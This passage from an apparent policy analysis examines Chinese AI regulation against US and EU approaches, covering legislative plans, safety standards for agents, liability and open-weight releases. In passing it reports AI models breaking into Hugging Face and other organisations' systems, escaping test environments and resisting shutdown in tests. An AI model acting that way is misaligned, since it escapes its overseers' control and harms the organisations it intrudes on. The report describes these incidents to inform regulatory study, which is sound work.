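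The claim is weakest for the United States. Its order concentrates on cyberattacks, the danger that most directly threatens national security, and the accord leaves companies to police themselves. The government showed in June that it can stop a release, but officials use this power without published criteria. Developers therefore have little idea what to test for, and stopping one release may not make the next model any safer.

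### Convergence, delay and reversal

Chinese and Western requirements have converged most clearly on content labels. China's mandatory labelling rules took effect in September 2025, and the European requirement to mark AI content in a machine-readable way followed 11 months later for new systems. Both are meant to let software recognise AI-generated material.

Governments are also converging on similar ways to manage frontier risks. CSIS' *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should write and publish safety frameworks. SB 53 and the EU code both require or expect such frameworks, and DeepSeek now has a similar policy. Outside checks are also becoming more common, through the American accord and the paid assessments of Chinese models. The important difference is that a Chinese company can abandon its frontier policy without breaking any Chinese rule written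 for frontier risks.

Countries are also converging somewhat towards leniency. All G20 members, including China, have endorsed non-binding principles that favour light regulation and advise against new regulatory agencies.

AI rules have not tightened steadily in China, the EU or New York. China softened its 2023 measures within three months and dropped its warning about deceptive AI and biological weapons from the chatbot requirements in 2024. The EU postponed its high-risk rules because the standards were late. New York dropped its ban on unreasonably dangerous releases before the law took effect.

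The US federal government reversed course most sharply. Trump abolished Biden's requirement in January 2025, then brought back a voluntary form of review 17 months later, after Mythos had shown what a model could do to computer networks. Officials who had opposed safety rules on principle changed course within weeks of seeing a specific danger to national security. The EU delayed its requirements because paperwork was unfinished, and no comparable shock has yet led it to bring the dates forward again.

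## Whether Chinese standards will rise further after 2026

A mandatory safety standard for companion chatbots is expected in April 2027, and one for AI agents is due at the end of that year. Officials have promised a general AI law several times but have not published a draft or set a date.

### The AI law in successive plans

Every year the State Council (China's cabinet) and the legislature's Standing Committee publish lists of the laws they plan to work on. In 2023 and 2024 the State Council listed a draft AI law among the bills in preparation, according to Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* (2025). This raised expectations, and Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) said the government would submit the draft that year. At about the same time, Chinese legal scholars published a model law that would have required licences for AI activities on a "negative list" and only registration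 for everything else.

The State Council did not submit a draft in 2024. In 2025 it dropped the AI law from its annual plan and promised only to "advance legislation for the sound development of AI". Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) noted that the law had not become a higher priority. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, argued that the new wording did not make the law less important. She pointed out that other laws, including the Stamp Tax Law, had also dropped out of annual plans before they passed.

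A place on the main list still matters, though she is right that a bill can survive without one. ADVANT Nctm's *China's 2026 legislative work plan* (2026) found that only four of the 16 bills scheduled for submission in 2025 were still pending a year later. The AI law has not been on the main list in any year since 2023.

The State Council used stronger language in May 2026, when it promised to accelerate "comprehensive" AI legislation. But the translated plan in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) lists no AI law among the 14 bills due for submission or the 28 in preparation.

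The legislature has moved even less. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026) lists 15 bills for further review and 19 for a first review. AI legislation is in a third group, which government departments research and draft and the legislature reviews if circumstances warrant. The 2025 plan's sentence on AI was nearly identical. CGTN (2026) reported that in March the legislature promised only to "strengthen research" on AI legislation.

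Government officials have sounded more urgent. On 31 July a spokesman for the NDRC, the planning agency, said it would speed up work on the "AI Law", according to ITHome's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026).

### The NDRC's statement of 3 November

Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of department at the NDRC, promised at a press conference on 3 November to speed up work on a "basic, comprehensive" AI law, and on laws covering data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. He also promised safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life of AI systems.

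Most of this was in the State Council's plan six months earlier. The main addition was the promise of standards for a model's whole life cycle. Of the five measures of tightening, this would chiefly affect how early in a model's life a duty applies. A standard that covered training would apply to models that companies use only in their own research, which the 2023 measures exempt. But in April the CAC moved the start of the general safety duties for companion chatbots from design to deployment. The CAC and TC260 will probably have more say over the new standards than the NDRC.

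ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), which draws partly on Bloomberg, gives a fuller account. Wang wants developers and operators to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. He also promised transition periods, guidance to make compliance easier, regular reviews of outdated rules, and regulatory sandboxes for individual industries. ifeng describes the plan as widely seen as one of the world's most comprehensive AI safety frameworks, which is premature for a plan without a published text.

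The duty to disclose incidents could matter most. California already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, and with a Chinese equivalent, regulators would learn about failures that a chatbot filing does not cover. Wang did not specify who would receive the reports, how soon companies would have to make them or what would happen if they didn't.

At the same press conference, the NDRC promised detailed plans for spreading AI through important industries, according to Securities Times (2026). Because the NDRC is promoting AI, it has reason to want standards that companies can meet quickly.

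### The Supreme People's Court on liability

Courts could make standards matter more before the legislature acts. On 7 September the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on how judges should decide disputes involving AI. Law professor Zou Xuegeng writes in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* (translated by Cowhig, 2026) that the opinion clarifies the rules on face-swapping and voice cloning, among other subjects.

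Under the official commentary that Yablonskaya described, providers of more autonomous systems are expected to take more care, but a court must still find fault before holding them liable. A recommended standard could help a judge decide what reasonable care means. If an agent paid a swindler after its provider had ignored a TC260 recommendation to make users confirm payments, the customer would have a stronger case than if no such recommendation existed. A provider that had followed the standard would find it easier to defend itself.

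This is an inference from how fault works, and only court judgments could confirm it. Lawsuits are also a weak protection against frontier risks, because they come after the harm and the victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attackers used.

### When the agent standard could take effect

China's earlier binding rules give a rough idea of how long the agent standard will take. The times below are rounded to the nearest half month.

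| Rule | Public draft to final text | Final text to taking effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot measures, 2023 | 3 months | 1 month | 4 months |
| Companion-chatbot measures, 2026 | 3½ months | 3 months | 6½ months |
| Labelling standard, 2025 | 5½ months | 6 months | 11½ months |

The result depends on when the drafters publish a text, so the next table tries three assumptions.

| Assumption | Agent standard takes effect |
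|---|---|
| A public draft on 1 March 2027, followed by a wait of 4 to 11½ months | July 2027 to February 2028 |
| A final text at the deadline in late December 2027, followed by a wait of 1 to 6 months | About February to June 2028 |
| The same 29 months from start to finish as the 2025 chatbot standard | November 2028 |

Mid-2028 still seems the best single estimate. The labelling standard, the only mandatory standard among the three precedents, took the longest. The other two were ministry measures, which can state a duty in one sentence and leave the tests for later. A technical standard has to contain the tests, or at least requirements precise enough to test. Wang's promise of transition periods also makes a wait of only one month unlikely.

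To meet the December deadline at the pace of these precedents, the drafters would have to publish a draft between mid-July and late September 2027. If no draft is out by October, they will probably miss the deadline.

The companion-chatbot standard will provide an earlier check. SESEC reports that TC260 expects the standard to be approved in April 2027. If it is, and it takes effect after the same one to six months, it would be in force between May and October. A long delay would be a bad sign for the agent standard, because both need tests for behaviour that unfolds over many steps.

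All these estimates assume that nothing dramatic happens. A serious accident could lead the authorities to issue emergency rules within weeks, and strong opposition from phone makers could delay new standards by a year.

### Reasons to expect stricter standards

Officials can now cite AI incidents when they argue publicly for new rules. ifeng cites the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's discovery that Claude had broken into other organisations' systems three times during more than 141,000 evaluations. According to Sina Finance (2026), Wang said the year's incidents showed that no company, industry or country could solve the problem alone, and mentioned that a Chinese model had helped deal with an international incident. The model was presumably Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face had used to analyse the break-in. Officials can use the same incident to argue for stricter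 rules and to advertise Chinese open models.

The leadership has made it safer for regulators to propose such rules, because a regulator who drafts a strict standard can now cite a senior minister as well as Xi. Two days after TC260 published its latest framework, China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wanted a comprehensive system for controlling AI risks to be set up soon.

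Some Chinese standards have also become binding over time. The labelling requirements went from a practice guide to a mandatory standard in about two years. The chatbot tests are still only recommended, and the CAC may see little need to make them mandatory while it can use them to judge filings. A mandatory standard would add much more for agents than for chatbots, because agents have no comparable filing procedure of their own.

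Policies like DeepSeek's make it easier to write a rule on frontier risks, because TC260 can start from a procedure that at least one company considers workable. A company that has already paid for testing may want its competitors to do the same. But a company can also publish a policy to persuade the government that no rule is necessary. It is too early to tell which effect will be stronger.

### Reasons they could stall

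The government wants people to adopt AI, especially agents, quickly. Mayer Brown's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the official target for the spread of new smart devices and AI agents is more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In March 2026 the government again called for faster use of agents, according to Xinhua's *China to create new forms of smart economy* (2026). The agent standard is due at the end of 2027, so if China meets its target, most of the intended users will already have agents when the standard applies. Strict requirements could then force companies to change millions of products.

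However, the growth targets discourage only some kinds of standard. A bank is more likely to use an agent if it can limit the agent's permissions and see what it did. In November, Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) described standards for particular industries as a "key lever" for spreading AI. Growth targets therefore favour standards that make products compatible and reliable, and are a greater obstacle to rules that delay a release. For the same reason, the number of AI standards is a poor measure of how strict they are.

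Competition with the United States will make Chinese officials wary of rules that cause delays. If Washington continues to let American companies regulate themselves, Chinese developers can argue that a mandatory test would handicap only them, when they are already short of chips and behind the best American models. That argument would be weaker if Congress passed one of the stricter bills now before it.

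Because companies have succeeded in softening expensive requirements, a first draft is also a poor guide to the final rule. When the agent standard comes out for comment, its human-confirmation and record-keeping requirements may be worth comparing with those in the final text, because each costs money or annoys users.

Designing the tests may be the hardest problem. A standard needs a pass mark, but results for dangerous behaviour still depend heavily on how the tester sets up the task. In Fangcun's shutdown tests, for example, an explicit instruction was enough to make DeepSeek's model allow shutdown almost every time. A regulator would have to decide whether to include such an instruction, and developers could then train their models for the test. Requiring a shutdown control that the agent can't reach would avoid some of these problems.

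### Two theories of the regulatory cycle

The Carnegie Endowment's history of Chinese AI policy attributes past changes to how secure China's leaders feel. They tighten control when they believe Chinese technology is strong and the economy is growing, and they put growth first when either looks weak.

Carnegie divides China's AI policy since 2017 into four periods. Until early 2020 the state invested heavily in AI and regulated it very little, because China was trying to catch up. Between 2020 and late 2022 leaders believed that Chinese companies had caught up in fields such as facial recognition, and economic growth reached 8.4% in 2021. Regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and wrote the first rules on algorithms. ChatGPT and an economic slump then led regulators to loosen their approach until DeepSeek's R1 restored confidence in early 2025. Since then China's AI companies have been strong,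 which favors tighter rules, but its economy has been weak, which favors looser ones.

The theory explains the concessions of 2023 well, but it explains less well why China introduced its first binding rules for generative AI that year, when its leaders felt least secure. Carnegie also reports that the number of services completing a filing rose from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024, and takes this as a sign that the CAC had become more confident that it could control what models produce. In this case, confidence made the regulator more willing to let products onto the market.

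The CAC tends to write rules when a new kind of product spreads among the public, as it did with recommendation algorithms, chatbots and AI companions. The economy and the state of Chinese technology then seem to influence how much it softens the rules before finalizing them. If so, AI agents would get a standard even in a weak economy, but a milder one.

Carnegie forecast in 2025 that China's leaders might impose more controls if the economy improves. This is hard to test while confidence and growth diverge, because either stricter or looser rules would be consistent with one of those two measures.

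Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in *High Wire* (2024) that the way the Chinese bureaucracy works makes regulation of technology companies swing between leniency and abrupt crackdowns. In her account, when the top leaders favour growth, agencies hesitate to act against successful companies, and problems build up. When the leaders signal that they want action, agencies compete to show their commitment and go too far. This damages business, so the leaders ease off.

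The crackdown of 2020 to 2022 is her best example. Regulators stopped at the last minute the share offering of Ant Group, the payments company linked to Alibaba. They opened an investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in New York, and they destroyed most of the private tutoring industry.

AI regulation since 2023 has been much steadier. Companies have usually seen a draft and had time to object, and the final text has usually been softer. The filing procedure also gives the CAC information before a product launches, so fewer problems should build up unnoticed. Zhang's theory is therefore less convincing for chatbots than it was for internet platforms.

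A sudden crackdown is more plausible in areas that the authorities have left almost alone, such as the release of open-weight models and the use of AI to improve AI, because regulators there have few intermediate measures available. If attackers used a Chinese open-weight model to shut down a Chinese hospital system, officials might well restrict all such releases before working out which models were dangerous. But several Chinese models had already escaped from test environments by November 2026 without prompting a crackdown, so probably only real damage inside China would trigger one.

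The theories differ most clearly about what would come before tighter rules. Under Carnegie's theory, they would follow good news, such as an economic recovery and a Chinese model that matched the best American ones, whereas under Zhang's they would follow bad news. The new five-year plan suggests that the government wants to avoid the worst swings in regulation. According to ifeng, the plan calls for regulatory sandboxes and "trigger-based" supervision, in which the authorities would presumably step in once a system met some agreed condition.

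### A binding standard for agents

Of the four possible steps considered here, the government has formally approved only this one. The main uncertainty is how much the standard will require.

Its drafters will probably find it easiest to compromise on scope. They could exclude simple assistants, or agents that companies use only internally, without weakening the rules for an agent that can spend a customer's money. A weaker standard would keep every subject on the list but let each company define "high-risk" operations, perhaps so narrowly that almost nothing needed a person's approval.

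Even a strong standard would do little about models that help attackers or deceive their developers, because it covers the product that uses a model. The same model could still be available for download without a permission system or an emergency switch.

### Frontier-risk tests as a condition of filing

The CAC could probably add such tests faster than China could pass a law, because developers already submit safety assessments. Extending these assessments to biological weapons, as Ng suggests, would require new test instructions and people able to judge the results, but no new institution.

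The CAC could start by asking developers for the results of any frontier tests they have already run. This would take DeepSeek very little extra work and would show which companies had nothing to submit. The CAC could set a fixed pass mark later, once testers agreed on methods. The authorities could also limit the requirement to the strongest models, so that a small company would not have to test whether its customer-service chatbot could help someone make weapons.

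None of the official 2026 statements described here proposes this step, and TC260 has already dropped a much weaker clause on the same dangers. Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, writes in Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) that over the next three to five years China should improve its rules on algorithm filing and safety assessment and, at a suitable time, move them from ministry rules into higher law. This would give the procedure more legal force, but the tests could stay the same.

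### Conditions on open-weight releases

New filing tests would not stop a company from publishing a model's weights abroad, so the government would need another rule to control that. It could require a safety assessment before publication, a waiting period, or approval for models above some level of ability. DeepSeek's policy already contains versions of all three.

The government has shown little interest in going that far. Wang said on 3 November that China would continue to encourage open development of AI. The policy has been a commercial success. ifeng cites a study by MIT and Hugging Face in which Chinese open models had 17.1% of global downloads over a year, compared with 15.8% for American ones. Developers had also built more than 170,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen. An approval requirement would put some of this influence at risk, because foreign developers might turn to American or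 European models instead.

Export controls are a more likely route than a general licensing rule. The proposal of October 2026 already singles out AI that generates malware or finds vulnerabilities, so officials could restrict a few dangerous abilities and leave other open models alone. They would find it difficult to decide when a general coding model had become good enough at hacking to be restricted. An accident would also make more difference to this step than to any other, because the commercial case for openness is strong until a Chinese model does serious damage in China.

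### A national AI law

An AI law would have the highest legal rank of the four, but it could be one of the least demanding. Officials describe it as legislation for the "healthy development" of AI, and much of what its supporters want is help for the industry. In 2025 a group of delegates to the legislature proposed more research funding along with four levels of regulation, from prohibited uses down to low-risk ones. The law could be as general as the AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law.

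Zhi expects China to keep using separate rules for particular problems and to pass a unified law when conditions are ripe, meaning when lawmakers understand how AI develops, how industry uses it and how well existing rules work. Conditions like these could justify waiting almost indefinitely. Meanwhile, local governments are trying out their own laws, which Outlook's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) describes as scouting the way for national rules on AI safety.

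Geopolitechs would be "genuinely surprised" if China adopted a comprehensive framework like the EU's AI Act, and expects something between a full AI law and today's separate measures. The forecast dates from June 2025, before most of the incidents and speeches of 2026, but the later plans don't contradict it. A law limited to general principles, the duties of each ministry and a legal basis for filing would fit both the forecast and Wang's description.

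The State Council's legislative plan for 2027, which should come out around May, will be a better sign of whether an AI law is coming than another promise to legislate faster. If the plan puts an AI law on its main list and names a ministry to draft it, a first review could follow within a year or so. Even then, the law would probably not take effect before 2028, because laws usually go through three reviews.
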